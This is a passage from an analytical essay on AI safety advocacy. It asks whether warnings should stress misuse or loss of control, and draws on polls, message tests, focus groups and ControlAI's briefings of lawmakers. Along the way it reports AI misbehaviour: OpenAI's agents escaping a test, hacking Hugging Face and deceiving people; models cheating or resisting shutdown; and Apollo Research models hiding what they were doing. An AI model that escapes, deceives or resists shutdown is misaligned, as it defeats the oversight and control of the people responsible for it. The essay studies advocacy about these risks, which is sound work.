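Third, Soares claims that presenting misuse in place of loss of control confuses people. Someone who has heard only about terrorists may reasonably conclude that the job is to keep AI away from terrorists. Soares also fears that advocates have interrupted some legislators who were starting to think about loss of control on their own. This seems right to me.

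The claim that advocates make enemies of possible allies is weaker. Soares points to Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who attacked AI regulation as helping China or established technology companies. He thinks they saw it as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry and might have reacted differently to a warning about extinction. Yet the same concern about China came up when an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on.

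Soares's remaining claims concern trust. If people believed that AI was about to kill everyone, he asks, why would they propose annual reporting requirements? Listeners notice the mismatch and suspect a hidden motive. AI companies face a related problem, because warnings about bioterrorism often serve as an argument against releasing models openly, which could benefit companies that keep their own models closed. Soares adds that advocates who talk only about biology this year use up credibility they will need next year to say that everyone is going to die. Both of his claims are plausible, but he offers little direct evidence for either.

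### The answers from other advocates

In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that people should state their concerns plainly and without shame. But he thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, since the listener may feel stupid or decide that the speaker is an ideologue. He tries to signal which of his claims are harder to accept. In his experience, people accept "AI is a huge deal" more easily than "the AI might want to take our stuff". A blog post had criticised him for making strange beliefs sound obvious in a talk, although he had meant to invite disagreement.

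Soares largely accepted this, so the remaining dispute is a narrower one over what to say. Shlegeris took the strong version of Soares's advice to be that advocates should always describe an issue as they see it, whatever the listener is like. He called that "obviously false", but allowed that it might suit Soares's personality, and perhaps many or most of the people they both know. He also read the dinner as evidence about which beliefs go over well rather than about how to express them. That reading supports Soares's advice when the choice is between misuse and autonomous AI, because an advocate making that choice needs to know which beliefs go over well.

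They disagreed more sharply about why politicians had become more receptive. Shlegeris attributed the shift in the Overton window, the range of positions people can take in politics before others dismiss them, "almost entirely" to better AI. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the release of DeepSeek's Chinese model caused a stir in Washington. He thought that examples of AI cheating or avoiding shutdown had mattered at least as much as gains in ability, and that blunt advocates had done much of the work of presenting them. His dates show that some people were receptive early, but they do not rule out Shlegeris's explanation, because ChatGPT had already startled people by the summer of 2023 and AI kept improving after that.

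If Shlegeris is right, an advocate's choice of framing matters less than the next model does. The framing could still affect how people interpret the next alarming event. *Explaining the Joke*, a post in favour of pausing AI development, argues that the public's response to a warning shot depends on the narratives and policies people prepared beforehand. Hugging Face at first treated the attack by OpenAI's agents as a crime. A legislator who has only heard about malicious users might keep treating such an attack as a crime, even after the developer has explained that no malicious user was involved.

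Predictions about what politicians will tolerate are also less reliable than they sound. *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*, a 2023 post, includes a complaint that people in AI policy confidently called global limits on computing power infeasible while insisting that AI progress was hard to predict. The complaint included a wish that they would admit the same uncertainty about the Overton window. This counts against the assumption that politicians will listen only to warnings about misuse, but predictions that blunt warnings will succeed are just as uncertain.

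Other commenters worried about overcorrecting. One warned that people have learned to ignore anyone who demands action on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed that this is a bad way to argue, and said that advocates who think the danger is large should not pretend it is small to seem reasonable. Another commenter, who put the risk nearer 25 percent than 90, said they could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without specifying what should happen next. They drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule and did not get the government they wanted. Even among people who fear loss of control, then, those who speak plainly will not all say the same thing.

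The participants could each find support for their own side in the same events. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast, rather dismissively, how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Some of Soares's friends thought the dismissiveness was a bad sign, but Soares thought it was a good sign that Cruz had raised the subject. Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, disagreed in much the same way about its failure.

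### Could rules against misuse make things worse?

Soares's claims are mostly about what happens during the conversation. An earlier forum post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, considers what happens if the indirect approach succeeds. Suppose advocates persuade a government to pass a law against AI helping anyone make a biological weapon. One company spends $2 billion to stop users from bypassing its safeguards. Another sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both have solved the problem the law describes, so they keep building more capable systems, until one of those systems starts pursuing aims that nobody gave it.

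The advocates then have to go back and ask for a different law. They must explain that they had been worried about another danger all along, and that the country still can't have the economic benefits it expected from solving the first problem. Officials may have built careers around the existing rules, and the companies will have complied with them. The post's writer also imagines the officials learning the advocates' real motives from a newspaper, and expects all this to be harder than explaining the main danger at the start.

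Warnings about misuse can also sound like advertisements, according to the post. An intelligence agency told that AI will soon be able to break into anything may notice the capability more than the danger, and may want the system for itself before an enemy gets one. Amodei's testimony had some of this double effect, since he asked Congress both to keep AI from bad actors and to maintain America's lead.

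Advocates who borrow a concern from another field can also get it wrong. The writer had seen a campaign group's web page claiming that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet, causing society to collapse. A security expert would have asked why criminals would want to shut down the internet, and pointed out that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws first. The group changed the page after the writer complained.

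The writer later added a note that the post no longer fully represents their views. Several replies to the post help explain why someone might reconsider its argument. One commenter pointed out that advocates can talk about extinction while asking for modest rules, and that working on those rules brings knowledge and contacts. Another thought that even imperfect rules would establish AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight.

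The second commenter supported this with a calculation. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI improves slowly enough to give people warnings and time to respond. If gradual regulation has a 50 percent chance of working in that case and no chance otherwise, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. If a more drastic strategy has a 5 percent chance in either case, gradual regulation is more likely to work whenever the chance of slow improvement is above 10 percent. The post's writer would presumably reject the 50 percent figure, because the post's whole argument is that rules aimed at another problem have very little chance of working on this one. If that figure were also 5 percent, gradual regulation would have an overall chance of 4 percent, slightly below the drastic strategy's 5 percent.

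The calculation shows where the disagreement is, but nobody in the exchange had evidence for the numbers. Some measures against misuse seem more likely than others to help with autonomous AI too. A requirement to test models before and during training could later include new tests, and officials would already know how to administer it. A rule that a chatbot must refuse questions about viruses would help much less if the system itself were the danger.

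### What would test these claims?

Most of the disagreement is factual, and researchers could investigate much of it. The table gives one possible test for each claim.

| Claim | A possible test |
| --- | --- |
| Misuse is easier to accept | Have the same presenter brief randomly chosen offices on one danger or the other, then compare what staff believe and what the office does |
| Embarrassment, rather than content, explains the bad reactions | Present the same autonomous-AI argument confidently to some listeners and apologetically to others |
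| Misuse prepares people for the larger concern | Return to every office some months later with the autonomous-AI argument and see which group is more receptive |
| Disclosing the larger concern late costs trust | Mention it at the first meeting with some listeners and only at the second with others, then ask both how far they trust the speaker |
| Better AI explains the new receptiveness | Repeat identical briefings over time, and track similar offices that no advocate has visited |

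These tests would be difficult to run on legislators, who are few in number and may object to being part of an experiment. Advocates also tend to care more about winning a vote than about keeping a clean comparison group. Tests on the public are easier, but survey respondents, unlike legislators, don't have to satisfy a party leader or draft a bill. A simpler improvement would be for campaign groups to record every meeting and decide beforehand what would count as a success. Briefings of British legislators already provide more meetings to study than a single dinner does.

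The claim that rules against misuse will later obstruct better rules is the hardest to test. Testing it would take years, and researchers might have only one chance to see what happens when a law has missed the main danger. They could look at how often governments have extended older safety laws to hazards those laws did not originally cover, though the comparison would be loose.

### When does emphasis become misleading?

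Soares believes that honesty works. Critics call him an idealist trying to avoid an awkward trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. Even if they are right about the trade-off, it would not follow that advocates may mislead people.

Nobody can mention every danger in half an hour, so leaving some out is not dishonest in itself. It becomes a problem when it leaves the listener with a false belief that the speaker could have foreseen. That belief might be about AI, for example that it will be safe once terrorists cannot use it, or about the speaker, for example that bioterrorism worries them most. The same sentence can therefore be candid from Inglesby but misleading from one of the guests at Soares's dinner. The guests later told Soares they were surprised by how well the official had taken the larger concern, and he says they have spoken more frankly since.

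Amodei does fairly well by this standard. He told the senators that autonomous AI might threaten humanity and explained why he was concentrating on something else, so any of them could have asked him about it. He was less forthcoming about the *Statement on AI Risk*, which he had signed two months earlier. It was a call to make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, but he summarized it as saying that these risks were "a challenge humanity should not neglect". His summary is not false, but a senator who relied on it would think he had signed something much milder.

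Some people in the AI safety movement are stricter and count hiding a belief as lying if it predictably leads others to a false conclusion, whatever the intention. But one commenter on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* thought it unrealistic to worry about seeming dishonest, because people in politics say things they do not quite believe all the time. A commenter on Soares's post similarly argued that a bill's effects matter far more than its stated purpose, and that any sensible politician knows the two can differ.

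Politicians expect lobbyists to choose their arguments, but they often rely on AI specialists to tell them what the danger is, which makes the specialist's role more like a doctor's. A doctor may reasonably begin with the less serious illness because the patient is ready to treat it. Most patients would still want to hear about the more serious one, and would be angry if they later learned that the doctor had kept quiet for fear of sounding alarmist.

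An advocate can check their own case by considering how they would answer if the senator asked, "Is this what worries you most?" If the plan depends on the senator never asking, or never reading the advocate's other work, the advocate is doing more than choosing what to emphasize. The same test applies to the remedies an advocate proposes. One participant in the thread under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* noticed that many people privately wish AI development would stop, yet tell outsiders they prefer to carry on with some safeguards. Another admitted to sometimes making this error, and now tries to say more consistently that they wish people just wouldn't build such systems.

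Advocates can be honest in this way without beginning with extinction or sounding certain about it. An advocate could spend nearly the whole meeting on biological weapons, provided they also say, in a single sentence, that they are more worried about systems nobody can control and would be glad to explain why. Saying so might reduce their credibility with a sceptical senator or, as Soares expects, increase it.

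## Which framing moves the public?

Researchers have tested dozens of messages about AI on the public since 2022, and messages about extinction have done badly at making people want to act. These results don't show that advocates should avoid talking to the public about systems nobody can control, as some advocates conclude. An extinction message says how bad the outcome is, but it can leave out the cause, as the *Statement on AI Risk* does.

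Severity (how bad the harm is) and agency (who or what brings it about) can vary separately, as these examples show.

| | Limited harm | Human extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People misuse AI | Criminals use a chatbot to write convincing scam emails | A group uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone |
| AI acts without being asked | An AI agent breaks into a company's computers during a test | A superintelligence that nobody can stop kills everyone |

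To learn which framing works better, a researcher would compare two messages from the same column. Most researchers have instead compared extinction with jobs, children or bias. Those subjects differ from extinction in severity, familiarity and how soon the harm might arrive, and any of these differences could explain a poor score.

### Extinction came last in two tests

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so they saw a typical message about three times.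 This method, maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as important.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

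These scores only compare the themes with each other. Everyone in the test received a message, so a theme that came last might still move people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, respondents would have picked mental health as best and worst about equally often.

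Comparing weapons of mass destruction with existential risk is the closest this test comes to comparing misuse with autonomous AI, since people usually imagine someone using a weapon. The result slightly favours the misuse framing. But the gap may reflect differences other than who causes the harm. Weapons are more familiar than existential risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that current worries about global security raised the score for weapons. They think existential risk did poorly because it is diffuse, long-term and without immediate personal stakes.

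Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. The first reason would apply equally to a warning about an engineered plague. The second is a bigger problem for the autonomous-AI framing, because many of its scenarios involve systems that rapidly improve themselves. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of any of these effects in messages about AI.

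The third reason depends on what people have lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced opinion and policy even though a full nuclear war had never happened. They argue that it worked because everyone knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people can respond to the threat of mass death when something they know about makes it real to them.

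Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, also found that extinction ranked last, using a method better suited to measuring action. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, outlined a plan to show groups different harms from AI, then compare what people said they would do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition. Its examples of harms were job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. In the trial, published in March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to different harms. The researchers registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

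The reported scores on its index of willingness to act include these:

| Harm | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index probably measures each harm relative to the others, since the top harm scored exactly 100. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study.

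Messages about jobs did best in the American test but fell well behind environmental messages in the British one. The Americans saw no environmental messages, so some of the difference comes from what the job messages were compared with. The American researchers' focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

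The extinction score in either test is little help in choosing between misuse and autonomous AI, because some readers may have pictured a terrorist and others a superintelligence. But given both results, an advocate who wants petition signatures should probably not rely on extinction alone.

Comparing AI to nuclear war can also put people off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the *Statement on AI Risk*. Some objected to treating AI as a threat on the level of nuclear war or pandemics, but might still have supported action to reduce the risk. Rethink Priorities warns that such comparisons can provoke a backlash, either because people care strongly about the other threat or because they don't find the comparison credible. An advocate has to weigh that risk against the main benefit of the comparison: it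 makes clear that the warning is about something much larger than lost jobs.

### Extinction messages can still change minds

Critics of extinction warnings have often said that these warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Political scientists at the University of Zurich, including Fabrizio Gilardi, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025).

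The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they had read, people remained much more worried about biased decisions and job losses than about distant disasters. An advocate who mentions loss of control can therefore worry less about distracting from everyday harms. The researchers varied how severe and how near the danger was, but they did not compare human misuse with AI acting alone.

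Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, varied the emotional tone of messages about existential risk. The messages were fearful, hopeful or mixed, and a comparison group received no such appeal. The fearful version raised people's estimates of the risk most. The hopeful version increased support for regulation most, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Both fear and hope made people more likely to look for information about the risks and to discuss them.

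Every version in this experiment concerned existential risk, and every version raised support for regulation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other tests, where existential-risk messages finished last, because the researchers were asking different questions. Trippenbach's respondents chose between an existential-risk message and something more familiar, while the participants in this experiment gave their views after reading either about existential risk or no emotional appeal. A message can be less persuasive than a familiar one and still raise support more than no appeal would.

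Some earlier evidence also suggested that extinction messages can raise awareness. *Paper Summary*, an account of a study of American and Dutch adults, describes ten surveys. Before and after seeing an article or video, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The researchers counted an item as effective for anyone whose estimate went up. Each survey had only 50 people, so a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the study is not much use for ranking the items.

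### The Hugging Face story in focus groups

The best evidence that the public will listen to a warning about autonomous AI comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like.

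The script that worked best had four parts:

1. It began with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. It then told the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their test, hacking others and engaging in deception.
3. Next came future dangers: people causing catastrophic harm with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans all by itself.
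4. It ended with six things the government could do.

The first-round script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, more details of the Hugging Face break-in came out, and the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering, and the story had "a sizable persuasive effect".

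The researchers had expected that starting with everyday harms would earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic ones without such an example. The first round suggests that this was not enough for conservatives. Listeners who already agreed that AI threatened jobs and children still needed a reason to believe it could cause a catastrophe.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the story, because there was no control group and the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time. They replaced a claim that AI was making people dumber, which had failed because users did not think it was happening to them, with a claim that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better. They also began admitting that AI danger sounds like science fiction. The rounds were two weeks apart, and news during that time may have affected the results. The summary gives neither the number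 of participants nor their dial scores, so readers cannot judge what "sizable" means.

Even a perfectly controlled version of this test would not have shown whether misuse or autonomous AI is the more persuasive framing, because the third part of the script presented two kinds of misuse alongside AI acting alone, and the summary doesn't report separate results for them. The Hugging Face story may have made all three more believable. A true story about misuse, such as the 2025 spying campaign, might have worked just as well. The researchers also replaced a prediction by famous people with a description of a real event, and conservatives may have disliked those people more than their prediction.

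The result still counts against the claim that autonomous AI is too abstract for the public. That claim was reasonable when the best examples were a superintelligence in a forecast and an agent that missed a coin in a game. A break-in at a named company is easier to picture, and it gives people some of what Trippenbach and colleagues thought AI lacked and nuclear war had in 1983. But the break-in does not prove that extinction is likely, and an advocate who moves directly from one to the other leaves a large gap in the argument for listeners to fill.

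In the second round, people brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that science fiction makes AI takeover seem like a matter for superheroes. These associations seem to have done less damage in these groups, possibly because the script itself mentioned science fiction and then pointed to a real event. Speakers may be easier to believe if they admit that the danger sounds like a film.

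The six proposals were for:

- the Department of Energy to test AI systems for risks
- AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- states to be free to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- citizens to have more say over data centres

In the first round, people supported these proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So an advocate may be able to win support for a kill switch without first settling which danger would require it. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

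Conservatives were also more worried than liberals about China and other countries getting hold of chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, although most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI development. Participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, or accept that AI would solve its own energy problems. This script was weak, but a better-written one might have done more to counter the Hugging Face story.

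### Calling AI a tool

Some advocates might try to influence beliefs about agency directly by describing AI as a tool or an agent. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) includes a small test of tool-like descriptions. The institute did the research between 2022 and 2024, before most people had encountered AI agents. It studied 8,255 Americans through interviews, discussion groups and surveys, including 7,867 in three survey experiments. Those experiments compared people who read a short message about AI and bias with people who read nothing, so they are of little help in choosing between misuse and autonomous AI.

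In the more relevant part, a pilot survey, the researchers first asked 250 people to define AI. Some described it as computation or as something people make and program, and others as a sentient, autonomous entity. Each participant then read one of five definitions, all of which described AI as finding patterns or connections in large amounts of data.

About 21 percent said the definition had changed their understanding. Two definitions worked best at teaching people that AI detects patterns and at reducing their focus on AI as sentient or conscious. One defined AI as a computer process for identifying patterns. The other added that AI does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do.

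This shows that a sentence can shift how some people think of AI. The pilot measured only their understanding of AI, not their fears or their support for rules, and none of its definitions presented AI as an agent. Everyone saw a definition and answered the same questions twice, with no control group, so some of the change may have come from having had time to think.

The pilot also grouped sentience with autonomy, as many of its participants did. An advocate of the autonomous-AI framing has to separate them. OpenAI's agents did not need to be conscious to break into Hugging Face. Someone who has just learned that AI only finds patterns may conclude that it can't do anything by itself. Someone who hears that an AI "wants" things may imagine a mind and stop taking the speaker seriously. The misuse framing avoids both problems because a person supplies the purpose.

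### What polls ask, and what they leave out

Polls are better than message tests for learning what people already think. The table includes a Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and a Politico survey, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. It also includes a survey of 1,007 likely voters from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

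| Poll | What people said | Who or what acts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, October 2025 (SmarterArticles) | 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control | An AI system |
| YouGov, October 2025 (SmarterArticles) | 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity | Unclear |
| Politico, September 2026 (Talking Points Memo) | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would wipe out humanity, including 17% who called it almost certain | Unclear |
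| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it | An AI system |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 78% preferred compulsory safety standards to no regulation, which 8% chose | Both people and AI systems |

The YouGov results separate severity from agency better than most. At least 10 percent of respondents must have thought that uncontrollable AI was likely but the destruction of humanity was not. More respondents thought the first was likely than the second, so people are not rejecting the idea of autonomous AI. But neither of YouGov's two questions was about terrorists using AI, so advocates can't use them to compare misuse with autonomous AI.

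The compulsory standards in the AI Policy Institute survey had to both prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. A respondent who feared only one of these would still have chosen the standards. The result is useful to an advocate who wants to show broad support for regulation, but it doesn't help an advocate decide which danger to mention first.

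The 84 percent figure should also be read with caution because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this statement combined a belief about the risk with a demand for action. For the same reasons, the 86 percent who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems did not necessarily expect to need it. The institute's forced-choice questions are more informative because respondents had to reject one of the options. For instance, 57 percent supported banning local data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was one with safeguards.

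Security messages seem to appeal more to the right. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported national-security testing of the most capable models. Republicans were also 11 points more favourable to export controls. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and Engagious heard more concern about China from conservatives. The parties differed less on the off switch, which 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported. These results suggest that a misuse message about foreign enemies could help an advocate persuade conservatives, though other messages may work with them too.

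### Did concern about loss of control collapse?

Some advocates cite a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about loss of control fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years, even as warnings became more common. This finding is hard to reconcile with what two of the foundation's staff wrote in 2025. If true, it would be strong evidence against talking about autonomous AI in public.

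Those two helped write *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which says that concern about loss of control was "holding steady", with around 60 percent of people concerned in various polls. It cites the Seismic Foundation's 2025 report and an international survey that the British government published in 2023. The paper argues that warnings about existential risk had failed to mobilise anyone. A fall from 67 to 36 percent would have been its most dramatic evidence, but the paper does not use it.

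The two percentages may come from different surveys. The Seismic Foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. The British survey took place two years earlier, which would match the period of the supposed fall. If the 67 percent came from the British survey, the drop could reflect a change in the question or in the countries covered. Advocates would need to show that the same question went to comparable groups both times before citing the drop as a trend.

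Later American polls suggest that the public is still worried. Reuters/Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults in September 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher quit, warning of extinction. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent worried that companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm from AI. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, though this small change may be chance. In Britain, Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, also describes a public that is worried about AI and wants it controlled.

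### Concern, support for rules and willingness to act

Someone can fear AI and support a law about it but still do nothing. Fear, support and action matter to different kinds of campaign. Public support is enough for a campaigner who wants to show a senator that a rule is popular, but a protest also needs people willing to attend.

Much of the public is already worried about AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears. In spring 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third, after corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both ranked above cyberterrorism and climate change. Neither is clearly a fear of misuse or of autonomous AI. For example, political operatives could harm the political process by making fake videos, which would be misuse, but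 companies competing for attention could also harm it, which would be closer to structural risk.

Fear of AI does not make it a political priority. When the Seismic Foundation asked people about important problems without prompting them, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* reports that in late 2026 large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. People also keep using AI, and in the YouGov survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

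Support for AI rules is only partly linked to concern about risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that perceived risk and trust in government both helped predict support for slowing AI development or banning advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies supported restrictions less. Yet participants in the Engagious groups supported six specific rules whether or not they feared catastrophe.

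The difference may be in how much people would have to give up. Someone can support incident reporting because they distrust AI companies or want to protect children, and they give up little by doing so. Slowing or banning AI would mean giving something up, so people may need to believe in a serious danger first. The experiment on tone fits this explanation, since fear had its clearest effect on support for a pause. Advocates who want modest rules may therefore not have to convince anyone that AI could escape control, but those who want development to stop probably do.

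By September 2026 the public was fairly open even to slowing or pausing AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing it would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. Common Dreams reports that 48 percent in the Politico survey favoured pausing development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing. More people saw at least a moderate risk to humanity than wanted a pause, so a good number of those who take the danger seriously do not support one.

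Extinction messages have done worst on willingness to act, which is the hardest of the three outcomes to measure. Most respondents can truthfully say they would consider signing a petition without ever meaning to look for one. Social Change Lab's real petition is better evidence, though signing it took little effort and the researchers put it in front of people. Nobody in these studies had to give up an evening, donate money or change their vote.

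### Testing who acts

None of the tests above changes only whether people direct the AI or it acts on its own. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to read one of two messages. The first would say that hackers might direct AI agents to shut down hospitals across the country within five years. The second would say that AI agents might shut down the same hospitals within five years while pursuing a goal nobody had given them. Adding two messages in which the same causes lead to extinction would let researchers compare the effect of who directs the AI with the effect of how severe the harm is. A fifth group could read nothing, as a control.

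The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 25 percent of people sign a petition after one message and 30 percent after another. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, or 6,250 people for five groups. The Zurich researchers recruited more than that. If Social Change Lab divided its participants into the eight groups it had planned, each had about 430 people. Comparing two groups of that size would probably detect a difference of nearly nine points but could easily miss one of five.

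Researchers could also use real events, since the Hugging Face story seems to have worked because it was true. The 2025 spying campaign would make a good comparison because AI did most of the hacking in both cases, but people chose the targets only in the spying campaign. Researchers could present accounts of the same length, then ask the same policy questions and offer the same petition. Advocates would learn much more about how the public responds to misuse and autonomous AI from this study than from another test of extinction against jobs.

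## Which framing moves legislators?

Legislators have reacted strongly to both framings, but accounts of meetings with them do not show which one moves them more. A warning about extinction has won signatures from British politicians, and demonstrations of misuse have shocked American ones. Most accounts come from advocates describing their own work, and each advocate used one main message. Their results are hard to compare because they measured success so differently.

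### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The fullest record comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching members in late 2024. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 she had briefed over 70 politicians from several parties, divided fairly evenly among the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. One in three agreed to support the campaign's statement publicly. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 first briefings by February 2026, 14 of them with staff alone. By then the statement had over 100 supporters.

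The statement first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and the economy, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

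When ControlAI first showed this statement to MPs and staff, they replied, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez sometimes believed them, but more than 100 people later signed it.

García Martínez begins a briefing with the *Statement on AI Risk* and hands over the list of people who signed it. Her listeners look for names they know, and some remark that even Bill Gates is there. She does not begin by asserting that AI could kill everyone, because a campaigner who does that has to prove it at once, she writes, and talk of AI escaping human control seems abrupt to a newcomer. About 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

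Next she explains that developers train an AI model rather than writing it line by line, and cannot simply read how it works. She sums this up as "grown, not built". Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. She waits until after this explanation to discuss agents and laboratory examples, such as a study by Apollo Research in which models pursued a goal while hiding what they were doing.

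She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that the products are safe before the public uses them. This comparison suits the autonomous-AI framing better than one with nuclear weapons does, because an unsafe bridge is dangerous even without a malicious user.

Most of the objections she hears are about whether the danger is real and who will deal with it. Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about it, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous. Others think a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

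One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions practical next steps much earlier. She had also expected large differences between parties, but found that a politician's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems.

### What does a signature measure?

A signature shows that a politician is willing to endorse a text that mentions extinction. It is weaker evidence that they fear autonomous AI, because the campaign's text, like the *Statement on AI Risk*, does not say how AI would cause it. The campaign also asks only for regulation that the government had already promised. Someone could sign because they worry about terrorists, distrust technology companies or want ministers to keep their word. Most signatories had probably heard about loss of control in a briefing, but their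 signatures do not show whether they were persuaded.

Some supporters have gone further. García Martínez reports that in December 2025 MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles, and that in January members of the House of Lords questioned ministers about the idea. A politician who wants to ban superintelligence is more clearly worried about the system itself than one who asks for regulation.

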